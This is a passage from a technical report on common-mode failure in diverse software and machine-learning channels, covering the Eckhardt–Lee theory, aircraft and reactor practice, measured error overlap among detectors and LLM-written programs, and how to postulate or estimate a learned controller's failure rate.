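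Two separately developed versions are like two random draws from this population. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because neither draw affects the other. In operation, however, inputs also arrive at random, so one has to average over them. Writing E for the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs,

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²]

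The variance of θ is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both versions fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])². The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is never negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two probabilities are equal only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

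For example, suppose teams write programs for the plant shutdown system discussed earlier. Almost all the difficulty comes from two unusual kinds of demand.

| Kind of demand | Share of demands | θ | Single failures per million demands | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pressure rise | 98.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure rise just after a restart | 1% | 0.05 | 500 | 25 |
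| Pressure rise with invalid sensor readings | 0.1% | 0.5 | 500 | 250 |
| All demands | 100% | 0.001 on average | 1,000 | 275 |

Each version fails once in 1,000 demands, so independent versions would fail together once in a million demands. These versions fail together 275 times in a million. The demands with invalid readings cause only half of the single failures but 10 of every 11 joint failures, because half of all teams get them wrong. When one version fails, the other has a 27.5 percent chance of failing on the same demand.

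A majority vote would help even less. On demands with invalid readings, three versions are as likely to produce a wrong majority as a right one. The vote fails about 573 times in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single version. If more than half of all teams fail on some input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely there.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, so they calculated the effects of distributions they considered plausible. In one of these, a version fails on average on two in 10,000 inputs. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. Because θ varies between inputs, reaching that level would take seventeen versions.

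The result describes an average over many possible pairs of programs, so two particular programs may still fail on entirely different inputs. Near-independent pairs such as versions 6 and 22 are therefore consistent with the theory, but a designer cannot count on getting one.

### Using different development methods

If all the teams find the same inputs difficult, the designer can try to change what they find difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that come from different development methods. One team might calculate the pressure trend from a physical model, for example, while another compares recent readings with a table. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. On input x, both versions fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over inputs gives

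P(both versions fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. If it is zero, the versions do as well as independent ones, and if it is negative, which a variance cannot be, they do better. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee's result remains the worst case even if the covariance is not negative. Mixing two methods of similar quality should therefore not raise the probability of joint failure.

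The possible gain from negative covariance is small, however. Suppose that method A fails with probability 0.1 on one particular 1 percent of demands and never on others, while method B does the same on a different 1 percent. Each version fails on average once in 1,000 demands, and the two never fail together. The covariance is then minus 1 in a million, the lowest possible at these failure rates, because the probability of both failing together cannot fall below zero. Positive covariance can be hundreds of times larger in magnitude. In the previous example, it would equal the variance, 274 in a million, if both methods had the same difficulties.

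Even a slight overlap removes the advantage over independence. If one in a hundred of the demands that are hard for A is also hard for B, the overlap is 1 in 10,000 demands, and

P(both versions fail) = 1/10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in a million

This is the same result that independent failures would give. To claim a better one, the designer would have to show that the overlap, weighted by how often the demands occur in operation, is smaller still. Estimating the two difficulty functions directly would require many versions from each method, but a real project usually has only one of each. Using different programming languages or teams is not enough, because two teams can still misread the same requirement or overlook the same rare condition.

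The designer could instead test the finished pair together, but a claimed failure rate of 1 in a million would again require millions of demands without a failure, and avoiding such tests is one of the main reasons to have two versions. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems with extreme reliability targets, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

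### Pairing a complex channel with a possibly perfect one

Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. One channel is complex and will probably contain faults. The other performs only the essential safety function and is simple enough that it may contain no design faults. For the pressure vessel, this second channel might close the valve whenever the pressure exceeds a fixed limit.

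Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel is faulty, meaning that at least one possible demand would defeat it. Both channels can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one is faulty, so

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty, the pair fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that a faulty simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.

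The multiplication is valid because whether a program contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, failures are dependent because a difficult demand can raise the chance of failure in two faulty programs at once. But a difficult demand cannot introduce a fault into a correct program, so the designer doesn't need to know which demands are difficult or whether they are the same for each channel.

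The designer still needs evidence for p_B. Mathematical proof or exhaustive testing can provide it for a simple program, but no amount of ordinary testing can directly measure the chance that a single program is perfect. "Perfect" must also mean correct for the plant's real needs, since a program can follow a mistaken specification exactly. The argument covers only design faults, not a broken wire, a blocked pressure tap shared by both channels, or a simple channel that shuts down the plant without cause.

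Uncertainty about the two probabilities can also bring dependence back. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both teams received a mistaken requirement. If they did, the complex channel fails once in 100 demands and the simple one is certainly faulty. If they did not, the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty. The average of p_A is then about 0.0011 and the average of p_B about 0.11, which multiply to roughly 120 in a million. The correct calculation multiplies within each case before averaging:

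0.1 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 in a million

Multiplying the averages understates the risk about eightfold. The simple channel's requirements therefore need a separate check against the hazard itself.

### Dissimilar channels in aircraft

The Airbus A320, the first civil aircraft with a digital electrical flight control system, uses four different flight control programs. It has two types of flight control computer, and each type has one program for its control channel and another for its monitoring channel. If the two channels of a computer disagree by more than a set amount for long enough, the system isolates that computer and another takes over. Ashmore and colleagues report that Airbus treated the differences between the programs as an extra precaution and did not develop any program less rigorously because of them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini add in *Modelling software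 design diversity* (2001) that certification did not rely on these differences.

Boeing put most of the diversity of the 777 into its hardware. Each of the three identical primary flight computers has three computing lanes with different processors and therefore different compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Accounts of the software differ. Littlewood and colleagues state that Boeing decided against diverse software because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Ashmore and colleagues state that different teams wrote the software for each lane in the same language, Ada. They add that on an earlier Boeing project, separate teams had asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Either way, Boeing had reason to doubt that separate teams would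 stay independent, and keeping them apart could have left more errors in the requirements.

In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues reviewed safety-critical systems that use diverse software. No one has reported a catastrophic failure from a software design fault in these systems, but the reviewers consider this only weak evidence that diversity helps, because careful development may have made each version reliable enough on its own. The versions did sometimes disagree, but transient hardware faults, as well as software faults, can cause disagreements.

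### Dissimilar channels in reactors

Reactor designers more often combine equipment that works in different ways. At Sizewell B in Britain, a software-based primary protection system can shut down the reactor, and so can a secondary system that uses no software. The primary system's original target was one failure in 10,000 demands. A later risk study showed that one in 1,000 would still be tolerable, and the UK regulator accepted that figure. Engineers still ran about 46,000 test demands without a failure, enough for 99 percent confidence in the original target.

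A channel without software makes the dependence easier to bound. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* considers such a pair and derives an upper limit from the software's overall failure rate and the variation in difficulty for the hardware. For example, suppose that the software fails once in 10,000 demands, while the hardware fails once in 100 on severe demands and once in 1,000 on the rest. Nobody knows which demands defeat the software. In the worst case they are all severe, which gives

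1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

The limit holds even if severe demands are exactly the ones the software handles badly. It requires the designer to know how badly the hardware can perform, which is easier to estimate for valves and relays than for a program.

Equipment that measures different quantities can also help a plant meet the NRC's requirement for diverse means of protection. A pressure limit and a temperature limit may detect the same accident, but they are less likely to depend on the same mistaken calculation. Designers can also use two programs within one system. In *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures for High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analysed a demonstration design with four redundant divisions, two running one program and two running another. A fault in only one program would leave two divisions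 working. Bao and colleagues warn that diversity adds complexity and may not address every source of systematic failure.

### The lack of a preferred protection

Ashmore and colleagues reviewed research, standards and past aircraft for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They found wide agreement that software common-mode failure is a real danger, but no preferred way to protect against it and no accepted way to measure how much protection a design provides. The main aviation software standard, DO-178C, recognises dissimilar versions but notes that how much they differ usually cannot be measured. In a common position on safety-critical software, nuclear regulators acknowledge that choices about diversity rest mainly on engineering judgement.

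One experiment in the review tested recovery blocks, in which the system checks one program's output and, if it looks wrong, returns to a saved state and runs an alternative. This handled 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74 percent, in a naval command system of about 8,000 lines written by professional programmers. Another study, of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website, found that using different languages made programs more diverse, but that multiple versions helped less as the individual versions became more reliable. Both results suggest that diversity helps, but neither supports multiplying two programs' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

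Cost used to be a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that large language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. But if one model writes them all, the versions may have more in common than programs written by 27 students. How often separately trained models make the same errors is a different empirical question.

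Ashmore and colleagues recommend combining several protections because each addresses different failures. A restart by a watchdog timer may be enough for a brief fault, such as one that occurs as an aircraft passes the speed of sound, but not for one that persists while the aircraft flies upside down. For sustained conditions, they expect extensive testing to help more than diverse programs.

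## How often do separately trained models make the same errors?

Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests that two separately trained obstacle detectors, used as redundant channels, will miss some of the same obstacles because some are hard for both. The theory does not predict how many. Measuring the overlap requires running both models on the same inputs and counting the joint errors. Since 2025 researchers have done this for image classifiers, object detectors and programs written by language models, and they have mostly found more joint errors than they would expect if errors were independent. None of these studies covers a learned controller in service.

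### Measuring overlap

Suppose two detectors, A and B, process the same 10,000 obstacles.

| | B correct | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| A wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The double-fault rate is the share of inputs on which both models are wrong:

200 / 10,000 = 2 percent

If the errors were independent, they would coincide on only 20 obstacles. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures is therefore

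200 / (500 × 400 / 10,000) = 200 / 20 = 10

The correlation of error indicators records each result as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and measures how closely the two records match:

ρ = (P(both wrong) − P(A wrong) × P(B wrong)) / √(P(A wrong) × P(A correct) × P(B wrong) × P(B correct))

ρ = (0.02 − 0.05 × 0.04) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.42

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same inputs.

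The accident rate depends on the double-fault rate, which reflects both how often each model errs and how much their errors overlap. The ratio and the correlation describe only the overlap, and they can give very different impressions of it. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) follows a convention that calls correlations above 0.7 strong. In the two-channel shutdown system with a beta factor of 5 percent, the correlation is only 0.05, yet the channels fail together about 51 times as often as independent ones would. For two equally reliable channels that seldom fail, the correlation nearly equals the beta factor.

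### Where shared errors come from

Two models can have several things in common, and each produces joint errors in its own way. The examples below are invented.

| Source of overlap | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | Both models lack examples of the same situations | No recorded drive includes a cyclist carrying a ladder |
| Shared pretrained parts | Both models inherit the gaps of one earlier model | Both detectors build on an image network that confuses pale trailers with the sky |
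| Shared labels | Both models learn the annotators' mistakes as correct answers | Annotators skipped half-hidden pedestrians |
| Similar architectures | Both models discard the same details | Both shrink the image until a distant child covers only a few pixels |
| Inputs that are hard for any model | The input contains too little information | A pedestrian in dark clothes crosses an unlit road |
| Disturbances that transfer | A change that misleads one model also misleads the other | A sticker on a stop sign defeats both detectors |

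Shared labels are a particular problem because a test may not reveal the errors they cause. If annotators skipped half-hidden pedestrians in both the training and test images, the test scores both models as correct when they ignore such a pedestrian, and the joint error is not counted.

Buying the models from different companies removes only some of these sources of shared error. Ghanem argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, that models from different vendors typically share public training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for random choices among the wrong options. A shared base architecture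 raised the figure by about 8 percentage points and a shared company by about 7.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even after allowing for company and architecture. This could be because accurate models have few easy errors left. Some of the remaining "errors" may also be correct answers marked wrong because of a mistake in the answer key. Agreement on errors matters in designs that compare two outputs, since the comparison can detect a fault if the wrong answers differ. But agreement on errors doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

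### Classifiers trained on the same data

By 2003, researchers who combined models into ensembles to get better predictions were already measuring how much the errors of each pair overlapped. Li and colleagues, who work for insurers, trained several kinds of model on the same data to learn when many might fail at once. For house prices, the errors of every pair were positively correlated. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks (a design specialised for images) were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other models. This suggests that using a different architecture can reduce error overlap even if the data stay the same. However, the image models learned from only 2,000 pictures, and Li and colleagues did not try to make them accurate. The errors of models good enough for a vehicle might overlap more or less.

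In another test, Li and colleagues trained eight house-price models, each without one input variable. The models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, and the correlation was strongest among models missing a variable with little predictive value. Similarly, two controllers that rely mainly on a camera may fail together even if their minor inputs differ.

They also adapted the same pretrained image networks to four data sets. Networks that did poorly on one set tended to do poorly on the others. This shows that a pretrained network's quality carries over to its adapted versions, but it does not measure joint errors, because the data sets contain different images.

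### Object detectors

N-version machine learning adapts N-version programming to trained models. Several models perform the same task, or one model performs it on several inputs. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested both arrangements on a car in the CARLA driving simulator, with 2,000 images from each of five forward cameras. They counted missed objects and false detections as errors. The table gives the average percentage of objects, including falsely detected ones, that every version got wrong.

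| Number of versions | One detector, several cameras | One camera, several detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Adding a second detector helped about as much as adding four cameras. The outermost cameras were only 1.2 metres apart, so they captured similar scenes.

Nagao and Machida also tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors. For each pair, they report the share of objects that both detectors got wrong and the share that at least one got wrong. These shares add up to the sum of the two detectors' error rates, which sets a minimum for the ratio of observed joint errors to those expected if errors were independent. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which belong to the same family, had an average error rate of 18.8 percent. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on at most 3.6 percent of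 objects, but both were wrong on 14.5 percent, at least four times as many. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were both wrong on 7.1 percent, at least 1.8 times as many as expected.

Detectors with different designs can still make the same errors. SSD and YOLOv5n come from different families but had the highest joint error rate of all 21 pairs, 15.8 percent. These figures may understate the overlap in missed objects, which matter most for collisions, because when one detector reports an object that does not exist, every detector that does not repeat the mistake counts as correct.

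### Cameras and lidar

Camera and lidar detectors can miss many of the same objects, even though the sensors provide different information. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The camera detector missed 53.6 percent of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8 percent. Both missed 31.2 percent, about 1.5 times the 21.3 percent expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was 0.40.

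These miss rates are far higher than a vehicle's failure rate. They are measured at single moments and include distant objects, as well as objects that the detector found but located too inaccurately. The breakdown by distance is more informative.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Expected if independent | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 1.8 | 0.16 |
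| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 1.2 | 0.51 |

Distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect, which explains part of the overall overlap. But even within each distance band, the two detectors miss the same objects more often than expected, so they must have other difficulties in common. Small object size may be one, since both detectors missed 46 percent of bicycles but only 23 percent of cars.

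The ratio falls with distance, while the correlation rises. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger error rate. For objects beyond 50 metres this limit is 1.3, so the observed 1.2 is close to the maximum. An engineer who looked only at the ratio would wrongly conclude that the sensors were most independent at long range, where they most often failed together.

Some disturbances affect a camera and a lidar at once. According to *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar, and it significantly increased safety violations in a driving system that combines the two. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also covers software faults that freeze or delay the data before the system combines it.

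### Programs written by language models

The most detailed recent measurements concern programs written by language models instead of human programmers. These programs are not learned controllers, but researchers can easily generate hundreds of versions, so they can compare several ways of creating diversity on the same problems.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary inputs, 66 percent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected if they failed independently. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72 percent did. This expectation assumes that all tests are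 equally difficult, so the excess includes the effect of hard tests as well as shared mistakes.

They then simulated majority votes. A program or voting group counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Single programs averaged 88 percent reliability, and groups of five averaged 91 percent. If failures had been independent, groups of five would have averaged roughly 95 percent, so voting achieved less than half of the possible gain. The next table shows the percentage of that gain that different kinds of group achieved.

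| Voting group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| Different programming languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same prompt style | 41% | 42% |
| Different prompt styles | 44% | 44% |

Combining different models helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. The best pairing of models achieved 69 percent of the possible gain with five programs. But even the most reliable combination was 97 percent reliable, compared with 98 percent for the best model alone.

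Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used general properties of a grid without checking how its values were arranged. Two programs can therefore fail on different test inputs and still share a flaw that would make both fail on some other input.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI coding agents to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. Of 69 generated programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming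 language often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

The ratio of 3.7 in this experiment depends heavily on one program, which failed 10,469 times. Its chance overlaps with the other programs account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. The 13 Pascal programs, which do not include it, had 419 joint failures against 2.7 expected, a ratio of 155. Because the ratio changed so much while the number of joint failures hardly changed, a report that gives the ratio should also give the raw count.

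Ron and colleagues found that majority votes among three programs failed an average of 131 times per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. Without the worst program, the single-program average would have been 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that more testing would have exposed.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of programs that fail only if both programs fail, as in a shutdown system where either channel can trigger the shutdown. The programs came from fourteen language models and a large collection of older human-written programs. Pairing programs from different sources could improve reliability, but the gain depended on the specification, the programming language and the settings used to generate the code.

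### Using the version that is right

A low double-fault rate helps only if the system can act on the correct answer. In a shutdown system, either channel can stop the plant, though this causes more false alarms. A steering controller must output one command, so it needs a way to identify the correct channel.

In Nagao and Machida's study, going from one camera to five halved the share of objects that every version got wrong, but the combined output got worse. Its mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, fell from 0.52 to 0.39 even when the system accepted every camera's detections. Combining four different detectors by majority vote raised the score to 0.61, from 0.59 for the best single detector.

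*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar gap for language models. At least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

### Which changes create the most diversity?

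No study compares all the ways of making two models different on one task, so the evidence does not support a strict ranking.

| Change | Recent evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Voting among programs from the same language model achieved about a quarter of the possible gain (Nogueira and colleagues) | The randomness was in writing the programs, not in training a model |
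| New data | Models without one minor input kept strongly correlated errors (Li and colleagues) | The test changed the input variables, not the training examples |
| New architecture | Joint error rates ranged from 7 to 16 percent between pairs of detectors (Nagao and Machida) | The images came from a simulator, and the detectors also differed in accuracy |
| New sensor | Camera and lidar detectors both missed 31 percent of objects, compared with 21 percent expected (Cao and colleagues) | The comparison used single moments and one main pair of detectors |
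| Non-learned method | A fixed check has no training data in common with a model (Ghanem) | This is an argument, without new measurements |

The sources of overlap suggest which changes to try first. A new random seed is the weakest choice because it leaves the data, labels, architecture and sensor unchanged. When inputs contain too little information, no change to the model can fix the problem, but a new sensor can help. A non-learned check, such as a rule that brakes when the lidar measures an object within stopping distance, avoids errors from shared training. Ghanem limits this claim to the kinds of fault that the check covers. The braking rule would still fail in fog that blocks the laser, and it would not prevent the vehicle from driving off a cliff.

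Ghanem also proposes testing such a check by dividing its miss rate on the model's own errors by its miss rate on errors from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the check is worse at catching the model's own errors, which are the ones it is meant to catch. The same comparison could apply to a controller and its monitor.

### The missing measurements

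The largest gap in the evidence is joint-failure measurements on deployed controllers. Errors on separate images are a poor substitute, because a controller's mistake changes the vehicle's position, which changes what the sensors record next. A useful study would run both channels on the same demands, in the mix that occurs in service, and count a failure only when a channel would have allowed the hazard. It would also change one thing at a time, such as the training data or the sensor, to show which changes reduce joint failures.

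Most of the existing measurements also come from models that fail far too often for a safety function, and estimates for more reliable channels depend on which measure is assumed to stay the same. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands. If the ratio of 1.8 for nearby objects still applied, both would fail together about 2 times in a million demands. If the correlation of 0.16 for the same objects still applied, both would fail together about 161 times in a million. The present data are not enough to determine which estimate is closer.

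## How can the failure of a learned controller be postulated or quantified?

A designer who doesn't know how often a learned controller fails can postulate the failure by assuming that the controller will issue the worst possible command and designing the rest of the system to withstand it. Alternatively, the designer can estimate how often the controller issues dangerous commands and use that estimate in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Postulating the failure avoids most of the uncertain numbers, but some systems cannot survive the worst command.

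### Assuming the worst command

A controller affects the world only through its actuators, so a list of its possible failures can be short even if its network has millions of parameters. In the vehicle with a lidar monitor, the learned controller can command any steering angle and throttle setting that the hardware permits. The designer assumes that the controller may freeze, send nothing or issue any sequence of these commands at the worst moment, and checks whether the vehicle can still avoid a collision. Sequences matter because commands that each look normal can together make the vehicle drift towards a kerb.

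Suppose the vehicle travels at 20 metres per second, with oncoming traffic 2 metres to its left. The steering can produce a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². If the controller commands full left, the vehicle reaches the traffic in

√(2 × 2 / 5) ≈ 0.9 seconds

The monitor takes 0.3 seconds to react and the brakes take another 2.5 seconds to stop the vehicle, but the collision happens after 0.9 seconds, so even perfect brakes cannot prevent it. Mechanically limiting sideways acceleration to 0.5 m/s² would extend the time before collision to 2.83 seconds, just long enough to stop. But with this limit, the vehicle could not follow a bend with a radius below 800 metres at the same speed. Assuming the worst command therefore often reduces performance.

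A designer who assumes that the learned controller will issue a wrong command does not have to explain the network or estimate its error rate. The assumption covers a misjudged cyclist, a misleading sticker and a corrupted memory chip, as long as they affect only the command. NRC analysts reason the same way when they assume that a digital protection system fails and ask what else would protect the plant.

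The assumption does not remove every number, because a safety layer rarely has perfect coverage. If the controller creates a dangerous situation once in 100 hours and the safety layer prevents 99.9 percent of the resulting accidents, the accident rate is

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000 per hour

The designer therefore still needs an upper limit on how often the controller creates danger.

### When the worst case is not survivable

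An aircraft in flight cannot stop when its controller fails, whereas a car usually can. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes NASA's tests in the early 2000s of a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network meant to preserve normal handling after the loss of some control surfaces. If only the learned controller can fly a damaged aircraft, an analysis that assumes the controller's worst output must also assume that the aircraft is lost.

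The worst error a learned perception system can make is to report that the road is empty when there is an obstacle. A conventional planner that works correctly would then drive into the obstacle, and a monitor that relies on the same report would not detect the error. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect, because images can be ambiguous and training data contain gaps and labelling errors.

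The fatal Uber collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved a perception failure. The test vehicle's sensors detected a woman walking her bicycle across the road, but the software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds, and Uber's system did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact. Volvo, the manufacturer, had installed a separate automatic braking system, but Uber had disabled it in favour of its own.

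A designer can keep a simple sensing path outside the learned software, such as a fixed lidar braking rule. The designer can also make a weaker assumption, for example that perception may miss any one object for up to two seconds. But someone then has to justify the limits of one object and two seconds, just as they would have to justify any list of credible failures. The justification will usually depend on how often failures exceed those limits.

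### Why the failure rate depends on the conditions

The overall failure probability of a fixed controller is a weighted average:

P(failure) = sum over conditions of P(condition) × P(failure, given that condition)

The table applies this to one controller in two cities, with invented figures.

| Condition | Failures per million obstacles | Share of obstacles in a dry city | Share in a snowy city |
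|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 10 | 89.9% | 70% |
| Rain or darkness | 100 | 10% | 20% |
| Snow | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Overall failures per million | | 29 | 1,027 |

The controller fails 35 times as often in the snowy city, although the controller itself is unchanged. Such differences are likely because training usually minimises the average error, which favours common cases over rare ones. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on a university hospital's patients and makes more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients. They recommend dividing the operating environment into scenarios and verifying the error rate in each, with stricter limits where an error would do more harm.

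Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes a similar method for a network that does not change in service. Engineers would divide its inputs into ranges, test it over many operating cycles in each range and fit a distribution to each failure probability. This suits a controller that reads a temperature, but for camera images the engineers would first have to choose categories, and a category such as "snow" would still include both light flurries and blizzards.

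### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can combine these conditional failure rates with the rest of a risk model. It consists of nodes for uncertain facts, arrows from causes to effects, and a table of conditional probabilities for each node. The probability of any complete combination of facts is the product of the matching table entries.

In the snowy city, suppose that the lidar monitor misses 1 in 10 obstacles in snow and 1 in 1,000 otherwise. Arrows run from the weather to both the controller's failure and the monitor's. Nearly all joint failures occur in snow:

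0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 100 in a million

Multiplying the two overall failure rates instead gives only about 11 in a million, because it ignores the shared weather. The network can also use current information. When the vehicle detects snow, the probability of a joint failure at the next obstacle rises to 1 in 1,000, and the vehicle can slow down. However, the network treats the two failures as independent once the weather is known, so it doesn't account for any shared cause that the analyst left out.

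Some harmful conditions are harder to recognise than snow, so a shift detector looks for them indirectly by testing whether current inputs differ from the training data. SafeML, one such detector, measures the statistical distance between the two and flags the model's output as unreliable if the distance is too large.

### The 2025 platooning study

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) connected SafeML to a Bayesian network for a simulated platoon of automated vehicles closely following a human-driven leader. An image network, trained on a German collection of more than 50,000 traffic-sign images in 43 categories, read speed-limit signs.

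For each sign, SafeML compared the image's pixel values with those of training images from the predicted category, since the true category would not be available on the road. It used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another. A resampling test then estimated the probability that a distance at least as large would arise by chance. By the study's formula, SafeML flagged the image if this probability was 1 percent or less in any of the three colour channels.

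The Bayesian network combined the flag with the vehicle's speed relative to the predicted limit, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. It then calculated probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". If the critical state was the most likely, the vehicle would fall back to a simpler form of adaptive cruise control.

| Situation | Fully safe | Elevated risk | Critical ML failure |
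|---|---|---|---|
| No flag, speed within the predicted limit | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| No flag, speed above the predicted limit | 10% | 32% | 4% |
| Flag, speed within the predicted limit | 2% | 13% | 54% |
| Flag, speed above the predicted limit | 3% | 18% | 42% |

Without SafeML, a misread sign could make a speeding vehicle look safe. In one case, "fully safe" was still the most likely state for a vehicle travelling at 80 km/h when the listed limit was 30. SafeML's flag was enough to make the critical state the most likely, even when speed and distance looked normal.

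The study reports ten cases with SafeML. According to its table, the classifier misread six signs, and SafeML flagged all six. It also flagged two of the four signs the classifier read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not consider these false alarms disruptive, but frequent fallbacks would make a platoon much less useful. The researchers also acknowledge that SafeML sometimes misses errors.

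Ten cases, chosen mainly from known misclassifications, cannot give a failure rate. The 54 percent depends on the probability tables in the network, so it is not a measured accident risk. The study shows that a flag can change the assessed state as intended, but not how often the assessment would be right on the road.

To use such a detector in a PRA, an analyst would need its miss rate and false-alarm rate under realistic conditions. Suppose the classifier misreads 1 percent of signs, and the detector flags 90 percent of the misread signs and 5 percent of the others. The probability of an error is then

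P(error, given a flag) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15 percent

P(error, given no flag) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9405) ≈ 0.1 percent

The detector reduces the error rate on unflagged signs about tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, which is still far too high for a critical function. The miss rate may also rise in new conditions. The National Academies explain that networks learn only the features they need for their training task, so they can represent a new kind of object much as they represent familiar ones. A detector that uses pixel values can miss small changes. One misread sign in the platooning study was unusually dark, which changes pixel values across the whole image, whereas a small sticker would change few of them.

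### The limit on testing

Suppose that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a failure-free test would have had only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

To demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), a test must run for about three billion hours without a failure. Driving day and night, one vehicle would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 vehicles would need about 34 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

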